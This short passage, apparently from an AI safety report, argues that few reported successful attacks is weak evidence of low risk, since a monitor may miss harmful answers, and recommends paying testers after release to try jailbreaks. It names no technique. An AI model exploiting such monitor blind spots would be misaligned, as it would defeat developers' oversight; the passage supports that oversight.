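A lack of reported successful attacks is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the monitor may have missed the most harmful answers. The developer therefore needs to keep paying testers after release, as Clymer and colleagues propose, and let them use any jailbreak they can find online or buy. If the new results push the estimated risk towards the limit, the developer should strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches it.
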